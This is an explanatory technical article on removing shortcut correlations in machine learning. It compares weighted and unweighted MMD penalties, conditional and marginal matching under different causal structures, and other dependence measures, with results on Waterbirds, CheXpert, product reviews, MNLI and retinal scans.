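Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the representations. Matching the representations more closely then raises the minimum error. In the bird example with exact matching, the right-hand side is 0.27, much weaker than the bound of 0.8 from the direct argument.

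Zhao and colleagues point out that their bound is not always tight. In their example, half of each group is positive, and the representation places the positives of one group on top of the negatives of the other. The groups match perfectly and the bound is zero, but any classifier's error rates on the two groups add up to 1. They also trained networks to transfer between three datasets of handwritten or photographed digits, in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original dataset kept rising.

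Reweighting removes the conflict between matching and accuracy. In the weighted data, waterbirds are equally common on land and on water, so the difference in base rates is zero and neither bound rules out a perfect classifier. Zhao and Gordon had suggested weighting for future work. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, developed an equivalent method for domain adaptation, where the new domain has no labels. They estimate the new domain's label proportions from the classifier's predictions and known pattern of errors, then match the new domain with a reweighted version of the old one. Removing a shortcut doesn't require this estimate, because the labels are available and can be counted.

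To see how the weights affect MMD, suppose an embedding records only the bird, with 0 for a landbird and 1 for a waterbird. With a bandwidth of 1 and the 90% correlation, the unweighted MMD² between land and water pictures is 0.50, even though the embedding records nothing about the background. With the weights, each group has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, so MMD² is zero. An embedding that records only the background has an MMD² of 0.79 with or without the weights.

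### Why the method needs both parts

The full training objective is

total loss = sum of uᵢ ℓ( h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ · weighted MMD²

In the weighted MMD², each pair of embeddings counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. With unlimited data, the weights in the first term would be enough, since the best predictor for the idealised population already ignores the background. Makar and colleagues add the penalty because weighted estimates from limited data are noisy.

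Weights may also lose their effect in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weighting the loss affects a network early in training, but that this effect fades as training continues if the network can separate the training examples by class. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, and batch normalisation partly restored the effect, but dropout did not. The finding is relevant to Waterbirds because a standard network can fit practically every training image. The weights inside the penalty should keep more of their effect, because they still determine which distributions have to match after the network has classified every training image correctly.

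### The risk bound

Makar and colleagues prove that matching in the idealised population limits how much worse the classifier can do elsewhere. If the MMD between the groups' representations in the idealised population is at most τ, then for every population in the family

target risk ≤ idealised risk + 2τ

Other populations differ from the idealised one only in how birds of each type are split between the two backgrounds. For each type, this changes the average loss by at most the type's share of the population times the difference between its average losses on the two backgrounds. Under the theorem's conditions, this product is at most τ for each of the two types, so the risk can rise by at most 2τ. If MMD² is 0.0025, for example, τ is 0.05 and the risk can rise by at most 0.1. For comparison, a classifier that answers 50% every time has a logistic loss of 0.69.

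The first condition is that the label is a function of the representation. This excludes the case in which landbirds from one group have the same representations as waterbirds from the other. The condition can hold only approximately in the bird experiment, because Makar and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels at random.

The second condition is that the loss and the loss multiplied by the label, as functions of the representation, both belong to the class of functions over which MMD takes its maximum, and so have a size of at most 1. If their size were 10, the limit would be 20τ. At the wide bandwidths that Makar and colleagues tried, functions that change over short distances can have sizes far above 10. The theorem gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but it would be hard to turn into a numerical guarantee for a particular network.

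### Learning from fewer examples

The penalty may also help when there is no correlation to remove. Makar and colleagues analyse a linear model, where φ(x) is a weighted sum w·x of the input features and the final layer turns it into a probability. Let Δ be the difference between the average land picture and the average water picture in the idealised population. If MMD is kept below τ, the component of w along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. This limits how much the model can fit accidental patterns in the background.

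They measure this freedom by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best model in a class can fit random labels on average. If A is the maximum length of w, a is the maximum length of the part of an input along Δ, b is that of the remaining part, and n is the number of examples, their upper bounds are:

- with L2 regularisation only: A√(a² + b²) / √n
- with the MMD limit as well: (Ab + τa/‖Δ‖) / √n

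For a = 4, b = 3 and τ = 0, the bound is 5A/√n without the penalty and 3A/√n with it, so the penalised model's bound reaches the same value with 9 examples as the unpenalised model's does with 25. The gain is largest when the background fills most of the picture and differs sharply between the groups but little within them. Since both expressions are upper bounds, comparing them does not prove that the penalised model learns faster.

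In the idealised population, this restriction does not exclude the best risk-invariant predictor, because that predictor has an MMD of zero. In correlated data without weights, its MMD is above zero, so pushing the penalty below that value excludes it. With weights, the error bound for correlated data depends on the largest weight and the average squared weight. In the balanced example, the average squared weight is 2.78, the inverse of the 36% effective sample size.

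### Two-step validation

The usual way to choose λ and the bandwidth is to keep the model with the best validation performance. Because the penalty can overfit, Makar and colleagues add a step before this one. They split the validation data into five parts, compute the weighted MMD on each, and use a t-test to compare the average with zero. They discard every model with a p-value below 0.05, then choose the best performer among the rest.

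The test is a rough filter. With five parts, a standard two-sided t-test detects a difference only if the average is at least 1.24 standard deviations above zero, so a poorly matched model can pass if its estimate is noisy. The test can also reject a well-matched model, because the estimate of MMD² pairs each example with itself as well as with others, which biases it upwards.

### Results on birds

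For their own version of Waterbirds, Makar and colleagues combined gulls and warblers with water and land backgrounds. They trained ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different data splits and pairings of birds and backgrounds. They tested each network on several mixes of birds and backgrounds and measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

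When 90% of the training pictures had the usual background, the weighted penalty did best, especially on the test mixes that differed most from the training mix. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting alone did best, beating both ordinary training and training on randomly flipped and rotated images. This is some evidence that weights still matter in deep networks, though these models could also use L2 regularisation, which Byrd and Lipton found restores part of weighting's effect.

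Makar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Using weights during training helped most, since both versions with a weighted penalty beat both versions without one. Two-step validation helped further, mainly by improving robustness. A network with no weights in either training or validation performed about equally poorly on every test mix, as expected from the argument about base rates.

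In a second experiment, bird and background were independent in the training data, so there was no shortcut to remove and every method was robust. The penalised networks still had a higher AUROC than the others on all the mixes, in line with the result for linear models, but this advantage depended on the choice of backgrounds. Many of the original water pictures showed small ponds that mostly reflected trees, so Makar and colleagues had selected 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes and produced about 19,000 backgrounds from them by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. With the full set of noisier backgrounds, the penalised networks kept their advantage in the correlated experiment, but no method was clearly better in the uncorrelated one. The theory predicts a smaller gain when backgrounds vary more within each group.

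### Results on chest X-rays

The second test used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the attribute. Makar and colleagues left out many of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They trained DenseNet-121, another standard image network, five times with each method. The table gives the average AUROC with its standard error:

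| Method | Sex and pneumonia independent | Same mix as training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty, two-step validation | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Ordinary training with L2 regularisation | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

Risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss between subsets of the data and uses no weights. A conditional penalty, which also needs no weights, reached 0.71 on the independent data. Under the shift, the weighted penalty beat the unweighted one by 0.05, which is several times the standard errors, but the difference between the unweighted penalty and weighting alone was too small to be meaningful. On the training mix, weighting alone did about as well as the full method, so the penalty's benefit appeared only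 when the link between sex and pneumonia changed.

The weighted penalty did not make the network invariant to sex. If its scores were independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis, its AUROC would be the same on both test sets, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.75. With the unweighted penalty, AUROC fell by only 0.05, but from a lower starting point. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence on the attribute also remains in their bird results, and they recommend human audits of the model's output in high-stakes uses.

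Ordinary training had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the training mix. This is odd, because sex predicts pneumonia well there and a network free to use it should do best. The large standard errors suggest that some of the five runs went badly. In the follow-up by Makar and D'Amour, who trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) instead of ten, ordinary training had the highest AUROC on the training mix, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The weighted penalty was worse on the training mix and better on the mixes least like it. A hospital that expected its patients to resemble the training data would therefore do better with ordinary training.

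The task is also far from clinical practice. In the follow-up, Makar and D'Amour kept only X-rays with definite pneumonia or no findings at all, 21,232 studies from a collection of 224,316 images. They excluded patients with other conditions, such as fluid in the lungs, because these can look like pneumonia. In both papers the researchers created the correlation with sex themselves, so the results don't show how strong a shortcut sex would be in an ordinary hospital dataset.

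Makar and colleagues developed the method for one known shortcut with two values, and only outlined how to extend it to attributes with more values. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar address datasets with many recorded attributes, where the developer does not know in advance which are shortcuts.

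## Product reviews: what to match depends on what causes what

The weighted penalty for birds and X-rays relies on the label causing the picture. Text often causes its label instead, as when a shopper reads a product review and then decides whether to click "helpful". Veitch and colleagues showed that the direction of causation can determine whether a penalty should be marginal or conditional, and that the wrong choice can make a model worse.

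### Counterfactual invariance

Their starting point is stress testing, in which a developer changes something irrelevant in an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", for instance, should not alter the sentiment that a model assigns to a comment. To state the requirement exactly, let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z then requires a predictor f to give the same output for every version of a text:

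f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero.

This condition applies to every text individually, and ordinary data isn't enough to test whether a model meets it. A dataset contains each review as its author wrote it, but not the version the same author would have written with the opposite sentiment. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for statistical patterns that every invariant predictor must produce and that can be tested on ordinary data.

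To find these patterns, they divide the text into three parts. The first is unaffected by Z, though it may be related to Y. The second is affected by Z but has no causal link to Y. The third is linked to both. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful as a result. An invariant predictor can use only the first part. The developer does not have to know which words or qualities belong to that part, because the argument depends only on its causal relations to Y and Z.

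### Text that causes the label, and labels that cause the text

In one of their examples, Y is based on the helpful votes a product review receives, Z is the review's sentiment, and the text causes the label. In the other, Y is the star rating a reviewer gives a film and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the text, as in the bird pictures. Researchers call this second task anti-causal, because the model predicts a cause from its effect.

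In both examples, Y and Z can be correlated without either causing the other. One possible reason is confounding, where they share a cause. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more readily. The other is selection, where both affect which examples end up in the dataset. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset even if it isn't elsewhere.

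A small calculation shows why the direction matters. Let all positive reviews be about books and all negative ones about clothes, with equal numbers of each, and let half of each group be detailed and half brief. Readers vote as follows:

| Share of reviews voted helpful | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (books) | 90% | 50% |
| Negative (clothes) | 50% | 10% |

Only the product and the level of detail affect the votes here, not sentiment. A predictor that uses only the level of detail is therefore invariant to sentiment, and its predictions have the same distribution in both groups because half of each group is detailed. Among the helpful reviews, however, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed. A brief book review can collect votes because book buyers are generous, but a brief clothing review rarely does. A marginal penalty would therefore not penalise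 this sound predictor, while a conditional penalty would push the network away from it.

For star ratings, the marginal penalty is the harmful one because, as with the birds, the groups differ in their shares of each label. Among films with the same rating, the unaffected part of the text contains no further information about genre, so the sound predictor's predictions match across genres and the conditional penalty does not affect it.

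### Three cases and two penalties

The main theorem lists what a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy:

| Direction | Why Y and Z are correlated | What must match across values of Z | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | Predictions among examples with the same label | Conditional |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | Predictions overall | Marginal |
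| Text causes label | Selection only, purely spurious | Predictions among examples with the same label | Conditional |

"Purely spurious" means that the unaffected part of the text, together with Z, contains all the information the text has about the label. If the text causes the label and the data involve both confounding and selection, neither condition follows from the theorem.

For a label and an attribute with two values each, the penalties are

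marginal penalty = MMD( f(X) given Z = 0, f(X) given Z = 1 )

conditional penalty = MMD( f(X) given Z = 0, Y = 0; f(X) given Z = 1, Y = 0 ) + MMD( f(X) given Z = 0, Y = 1; f(X) given Z = 1, Y = 1 )

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) later used the marginal form for reward models, which score the answers of language models.

### Why a model cannot satisfy both

A developer who doesn't know the causal structure might be tempted to apply both penalties. With a two-valued label that is correlated with the attribute, this would destroy the model. Take any output, such as the prediction "helpful", and let a₁ and a₀ be the rates at which the model gives it to examples with Y = 1 and Y = 0. If the conditional penalty is zero, these two rates are the same for both values of Z, and the overall rate in a group is

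P(output | Z = z) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) · P(Y = 1 | Z = z)

If the marginal penalty is also zero, the overall rate is the same in both groups, so

(a₁ − a₀) · ( P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ) = 0

The second factor is not zero, because label and attribute are correlated. So a₁ = a₀, and the model gives the output equally often whatever the true label is. This applies to every output, so the predictions are independent of the label. Reweighting avoids the problem by making the second factor zero.

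With three labels, a model can satisfy both conditions and still distinguish some of the labels. Suppose one value of Z makes label A more common and makes B and C less common by equal amounts. The model can still tell B from C, but its predictions on examples labelled A must be an even mixture of its predictions on those labelled B and those labelled C, so it can't single out A.

The same conflict also arises in fairness research. When Z is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, the marginal condition is demographic parity. The conditional one is equalised odds, which requires equal rates of each prediction across groups among people with the same true label. Counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could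 be the basic aim, with the causal structure used to choose between the other two, but they leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

Their theorem shows that invariance implies matching, but not the converse. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give conditions under which the two are equivalent. In their example of predicting reoffending, race affects whether the police report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one, and counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. If social status and disease both affect whether a patient has laboratory tests, and the data include only tested patients, it is equivalent to equalised odds. If a bank has data only on customers with certain finances, it is equivalent to calibration, which neither of the two penalties enforces.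 Calibration requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people who receive the same prediction.

Anthis and Veitch checked these results on census data with a simulated protected group. In the first case, a counterfactually fair predictor had a demographic-parity difference (the gap between the groups' overall rates) of 0.0005 and an equalised-odds difference of 0.09. In the second case, the demographic-parity difference was 0.13 and the equalised-odds difference was 0.002. The equivalence assumes faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel exactly.

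### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with each penalty at many values of λ up to 128. They applied MMD to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities instead of the embeddings, using a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10. Log-probabilities seldom differ by as much as 10, so the penalty probably compared little more than the groups' averages. In the review data, each batch of 1,024 typically had about 150 examples of even the rarest combination of label and attribute, whereas a Waterbirds batch of 64 contains, on average, less than one waterbird on land.

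The first experiment used an artificial attribute that the researchers could change at will. They took the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of clothing reviews, with a high or low star rating as the label, and flipped a coin for each review. The result determined which of two meaningless suffixes they added to the words "the" and "a" (or "and" and "the", according to the paper's appendix). They then resampled the reviews so that the coin and label agreed only 30% of the time. A model could therefore reach 70% accuracy from the suffixes alone.

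Swapping the suffixes produces exactly the text that would have existed if the coin had landed the other way, so this experiment measures counterfactual invariance directly. The task is anti-causal, and the conditional penalty did better, as the theorem predicts. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed the predicted label for as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little loss of accuracy, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties stabilised the predicted probabilities, but only in models with very low accuracy, as one would expect from a model that nearly satisfies both conditions.

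The second experiment used sentiment as the attribute, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review had many helpful votes. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing" (boots, for instance, usually aren't). Label and sentiment again agreed 30% of the time in both training sets. To test the models, Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones from a list, and vice versa.

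Lowering the right kind of MMD made the predictions less sensitive to these swaps on both tasks. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. The reversal that Makar and D'Amour observed in chest X-rays suggests why. Suppose a model ignores sentiment and tags 80% of true clothing items and 20% of other items as clothing. Clothing makes up 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones, so the model predicts "clothing" for 38% of the positive reviews and 62% of the negative ones. To equalise these rates, the model has to raise its predictions for positive reviews and lower them for negative ones, which it can do only by responding to sentiment.

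They also tested the models on reviews in which the link between label and sentiment was weaker or reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the link moved away from the training condition, and on the causal task it was worse than chance when label and sentiment agreed 80% of the time. Models with the matching penalty did best under these shifts, although they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

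These results support the theorem, but the two tasks are partly artificial. Veitch and colleagues created the confounding in the causal task by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. In ordinary data, sentiment might also affect how readers vote, and nobody can determine the true causal graph from the reviews. Swapping adjectives from a list also changes only part of what makes a review positive or negative.

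The third experiment used an unplanned correlation in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are much more often contradictions. The task is anti-causal because the dataset's makers gave annotators a label and asked them to write a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy considerably and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

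*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) later found a much smaller benefit from a conditional MMD penalty. When a smaller language model was trained on MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% with the penalty and 61.6% with no remedy. The paper's own penalty reached 76.0%. It uses distance correlation, which in this setting measures whether examples with the same label but different attributes also tend to have different predictions. Both penalties aim at the same independence, so the gap must come from how the penalty measures it or how well the training was tuned. Choosing the right condition evidently doesn't guarantee that an MMD penalty will enforce it well.

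### Matching groups without invariance for each example

Even a conditional penalty of exactly zero does not make a model counterfactually invariant. Consider a network whose one-dimensional embedding is

φ = Y + N if Z = 0, and φ = Y − N if Z = 1

where N is +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, independently of Y and Z. For instance, N could represent whether a film review is long or short, in a model that counts length in a film's favour for one genre and against it for the other. The network predicts Y = 1 if φ is above 0.5.

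Among examples with Y = 0, φ is equally likely to be −0.6 or 0.6 for either value of Z. Among those with Y = 1, it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. The groups match within each label, so the conditional penalty is zero. But changing Z from 0 to 1 has the following effect on individual examples:

| | N = +0.6 | N = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | φ falls from 0.6 to −0.6 | φ rises from −0.6 to 0.6 |
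| Y = 1 | φ falls from 1.6 to 0.4 | φ rises from 0.4 to 1.6 |

All four changes cross the threshold, so every prediction flips. This classifier is right only half the time, so the prediction loss would penalise it. But a useful classifier can have the same fault. If N is ±0.2 for half the examples and ±0.6 for the other half, the classifier is right 75% of the time and the groups still match, yet changing Z flips half of its predictions.

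Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions sets a general limit on how often predictions would change with Z. In their simplest example, a two-valued outcome has the same distribution in both groups. If one of the values occurs in half of each group, the share of cases that would change with Z can be anything from zero to 100%. If it occurs in 90% of each group, the share can be anything up to 20%. They also prove that when all the variables are discrete, almost no causal model that satisfies the independence conditions is invariant (the invariant ones have measure zero).

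"Almost every" refers here to models picked at random from all the mathematical possibilities, and real data do not arise that way. In Waterbirds, the bird's pixels stay the same when the background changes, so a predictor that uses only those pixels is invariant. Fawkes and Evans's results are consistent with this. They are a greater concern when Z affects every part of the input, because in nearly all discrete models of that kind, only a constant prediction is invariant.

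In their original paper, Veitch and colleagues acknowledged this gap as a fundamental restriction of observational data, which contain only one version of each example. They describe matching as in some sense the closest available substitute for the real test, and report that lowering the right MMD made individual predictions more stable in their experiments. That is reasonable evidence for those datasets, but a developer can't repeat the check without altered texts.

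Anthis and Veitch's faithfulness assumption would exclude the example above, because the effects of Z on long and short reviews cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be an odd coincidence in a natural process. It is less odd in a network trained to reduce a measure of the difference between groups, since cancellation is one way to reduce that measure.

### Performance on new data

Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee for data from a new source. Among all counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss on the new one. The causal structure and the share of each label must stay the same, so that only the distribution of the confounder or the rule for selecting examples changes. One of three further conditions must also hold:

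- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the correlation comes from selection only, and it is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, the correlation comes from confounding only and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect adds to that of the text.

The effects in the table of helpful votes are additive, as the theorem requires, because detail adds 40 percentage points for both books and clothes. When half of the reviews are about books, a predictor that uses only detail should give detailed reviews a 70% chance of being helpful and brief ones 30%. If 90% of the reviews were about books, the correct figures would be 86% and 46%. The gap is still 40 points, but both figures are higher, which is why the theorem also requires the share of each label to stay the same. If detail made no difference for books but raised the share of helpful clothes reviews from 10%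 to 90%, the same increase in books would shrink the gap from 40 points to 8, and it would be impossible to work out the new gap from the training data.

The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor overall. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the text contains a single feature that is present only when Y and Z are both 1. Because the feature depends on Z, an invariant predictor has to ignore it and give the same answer for every text. Yet in any population, Y is certain to be 1 when the feature is present. If the correlation is purely spurious, such mixed features add no information, and the data contain enough exceptions to it, the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss.

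The guarantee covers predictors that are truly invariant, while the penalty enforces only matching. This gap matters less than one might expect for anti-causal tasks. Makar and D'Amour prove that equalised odds is enough for risk invariance, which means that average loss stays constant and is also the aim of the weighted penalty. For example, the classifier with N at ±0.2 or ±0.6 is right 75% of the time however strongly Y and Z are correlated, even though half of its predictions depend on Z. A user who cares about average accuracy is unaffected when the correlation changes, but a person whose own prediction depends on their sex or race may reasonably object.

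### Choosing the penalty from a causal graph

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the idea into a general procedure. The developer states how each recorded attribute is related to the label, and the algorithm derives the independence conditions that the true causes of the label satisfy. It then adds an MMD penalty for each attribute. For tasks in which features cause the label, they distinguish four kinds of relation:

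| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Valid penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hospital, for tumours in tissue samples | Either |
| Label causes attribute | Negation words in MNLI | Conditional |
| Confounded | Region, for land use in satellite images | Marginal |
| Selected | Data collection that depends on both | Conditional |

No penalty is valid in every row if an attribute can have any of these relations. Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that, for any single fixed independence condition, there is a dataset on which a method that relies on it can't produce a risk-invariant predictor. They suggest this explains why methods that did well on some datasets in earlier comparisons failed on others.

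That result depends on the features causing the label. In the anti-causal version of their graph, matching within each label is valid for all four relations. Kavak and colleagues also show that, in anti-causal tasks, matching predictions within each label removes the influence of the recorded attributes. This holds whether the attributes are confounders, such as age in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, are linked to the label by selection, or are effects of the label. The difficult choice therefore arises mainly when the input causes the label. Even disagreement about the graph does not always change which penalty is appropriate. For MNLI, Kaur and colleagues draw the text causing the label and Veitch and colleagues draw the label causing the text, but the conditional penalty is appropriate under both graphs.

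To measure the cost of a wrong choice, Kaur and colleagues used photographs of toys in five categories, where the lighting went with the category in 90% or 95% of the training pictures and was unrelated to it in the test pictures. The training pictures came from two sources with different toys, so the correct penalty compared lighting conditions among pictures with the same category and the same source:

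| Lighting groups compared | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each source | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and source | 85.4% |

Even the wrong penalties beat ordinary training here, but Kaur and colleagues had tuned every method on validation pictures that resembled the test set, which a developer rarely has. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, reduced accuracy to below 40% when the groups were compared only within each source, but hardly changed it with the correct penalty. The weight therefore matters much less when the groups are chosen correctly.

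On Waterbirds, where the conditional penalty is the right one, a standard marginal MMD method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.1%, a standard conditional method reached 77.0%, and Kaur and colleagues' conditional method reached 84.5%. The two conditional methods enforce the same independence using the same information, so implementation details account for the 7.5-point gap between them. That gap is almost as large as the 8.9-point gap between the standard marginal and conditional methods.

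The developer still has to supply the relation between attribute and label. A statistical test can show whether the two are correlated, but in general the data can't show why. Kaur and colleagues argue that people often know the reason from how they collected the data. In the paper's satellite-image example, Kaur and colleagues reason that some land uses are over-represented in certain regions because images from those regions are easier to get, which makes region a confounded attribute.

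Reweighting does not remove the need for this choice, and combining it with the wrong penalty can do harm. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) repeated the helpfulness task with artificial suffixes. With a medium- or high-strength marginal penalty on the original data, accuracy barely varied as the link between suffix and helpfulness changed. When they first balanced the data so that suffix and label were independent, a medium-strength penalty made accuracy vary more, and accuracy was lower overall.

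In the table of helpful votes, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed before balancing. Balancing gives more weight to unhelpful positive reviews, which are mostly brief, and to helpful negative ones, which are mostly detailed. Detailed reviews then make up 40% of the positive group and 60% of the negative group, so a marginal penalty pushes the network away from using detail, the one feature it should use. Weights and a marginal penalty work together for birds because the label causes the picture, but they work against each other for helpful votes.

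A correct graph must also include the other attributes that matter. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the attribute. About half of the women and 7% of the men in the data are blond. A conditional MMD penalty cut the equalised-odds gap from 0.243 to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%, with a large spread between runs. They suspect that a further attribute is related to both hair colour and gender. If they are right, the penalty removed the network's dependence on gender but left it relying on an unrecorded attribute.

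## Medical images: maximum mean discrepancy compared with other measures

The gap between distance correlation and MMD on MNLI suggests that how a penalty measures a difference can matter as much as which examples it compares. Müller and Berens compared several measures on medical images, and MMD was among the weakest. However, their MMD term does not compare groups of patients, so the result needs careful interpretation.

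### The design of the benchmark

The benchmark uses three collections of images, each with a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute:

| Images | Label | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST: handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| CheXpert: chest X-rays | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or none | Patient's sex |
| OCT: cross-sectional scans of the retina | Drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | An artificial filter that weakens a narrow band of spatial frequencies, or no filter |

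Müller and Berens subsampled the training data so that 95% of the images had the usual combination of label and attribute, while each label and each attribute value made up about half of the set. They justify this strong correlation by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source.

They tested each network on the collection's original test set, on a balanced set in which label and attribute were unrelated, and on an inverted set in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. The inverted set exposes a shortcut most clearly, because a classifier that detected only the attribute would have an AUROC of 5 on it, compared with 50 on the balanced set and 95 on data like the training set (guessing gives 50).

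The networks also differ from those in earlier sections. The encoder turns each image into just four numbers and splits them into two blocks of two. One linear layer predicts the disease from the task block, and another predicts the attribute from the attribute block. The training loss is

average of the two prediction losses + λ · D(task block, attribute block)

where D measures the dependence between the blocks. The idea is to give the attribute a place of its own and then to keep it out of the task block. Ordinary training sets λ to zero.

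Müller and Berens also tried rebalancing, alone and with each penalty. They drew images with rare combinations of label and attribute more often, with replacement, until the two were no longer correlated. The weights that Makar and colleagues used in their pneumonia experiment on the same X-ray collection have the same aim. At a correlation of 95%, each rare image has to be drawn 19 times as often as a common one, and the effective sample size falls to 19% of the actual sample size.

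### An adversary, distance correlation and mutual information

The adversarial method uses a single representation without blocks. One classifier learns to predict the disease from it and a second learns to predict the attribute. The encoder minimises

loss on the disease − λ · loss on the attribute

so it improves when the second classifier gets worse. In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the second classifier. It passes the representation on unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so that one ordinary training step improves the classifier and makes the encoder's output harder for it to use. MMD also involves a search for the function that best separates two groups, but the kernel gives the answer by formula. An adversary has to be trained and must keep up with a changing encoder. If it falls behind, its loss is high even though the attribute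 is still there to be found.

Distance correlation needs no second network. For each batch, the program makes a table of the distances between every pair of images' task blocks, subtracts the row and column averages, and adds back the overall average. It does the same for the attribute blocks, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and averages the products. The square root of the result is the distance covariance, which is large if images that are far apart in one block also tend to be far apart in the other. Dividing it by the geometric mean of each block's distance covariance with itself gives a number between 0 and 1, which in the full population is 0 only if the blocks are independent. There is no bandwidth to choose, and a network can't lower the penalty by shrinking all the embeddings, because scaling them by the same factor doesn't change the distance correlation.

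Mutual information measures how much one block reveals about the other, and it too is zero only under independence. It is hard to compute for continuous vectors, so Müller and Berens used MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation. A network T learns to give high scores to true pairs (both blocks from the same image) and low scores to mismatched pairs (blocks from different images). For any T,

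mutual information ≥ average of T over true pairs − log( average of e^T over mismatched pairs )

Training T raises the right-hand side towards the true value, and training the encoder lowers it. Since the right-hand side is only a lower bound, a small value proves independence only if T is good enough. Müller and Berens therefore updated T on many batches for each update of the encoder, which makes the method slow.

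### Results under a reversed correlation

Each cell of the table gives the AUROC on the inverted test set without and with rebalancing, averaged over five training runs:

| Penalty | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 / 97 | 46 / 84 | 74 / 90 |
| Adversary | 96 / 96 | 64 / 72 | 93 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 98 | 49 / 85 | 88 / 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 / 97 | 85 / 84 | 97 / 97 |
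| MMD between the blocks | 91 / 97 | 49 / 77 | 82 / 93 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all the improvement. Its AUROC of 84 is statistically indistinguishable from the best penalties' 85, since the standard deviations are between 3 and 5. MMD alone was hardly better than ordinary training, and adding it to rebalancing lowered the AUROC by 7 points. Even on the balanced X-rays, MMD scored lower than ordinary training (74 against 79). The penalties were most useful on the retinal scans, where distance correlation with rebalancing reached 98 in every run, while rebalancing alone varied widely around 90.

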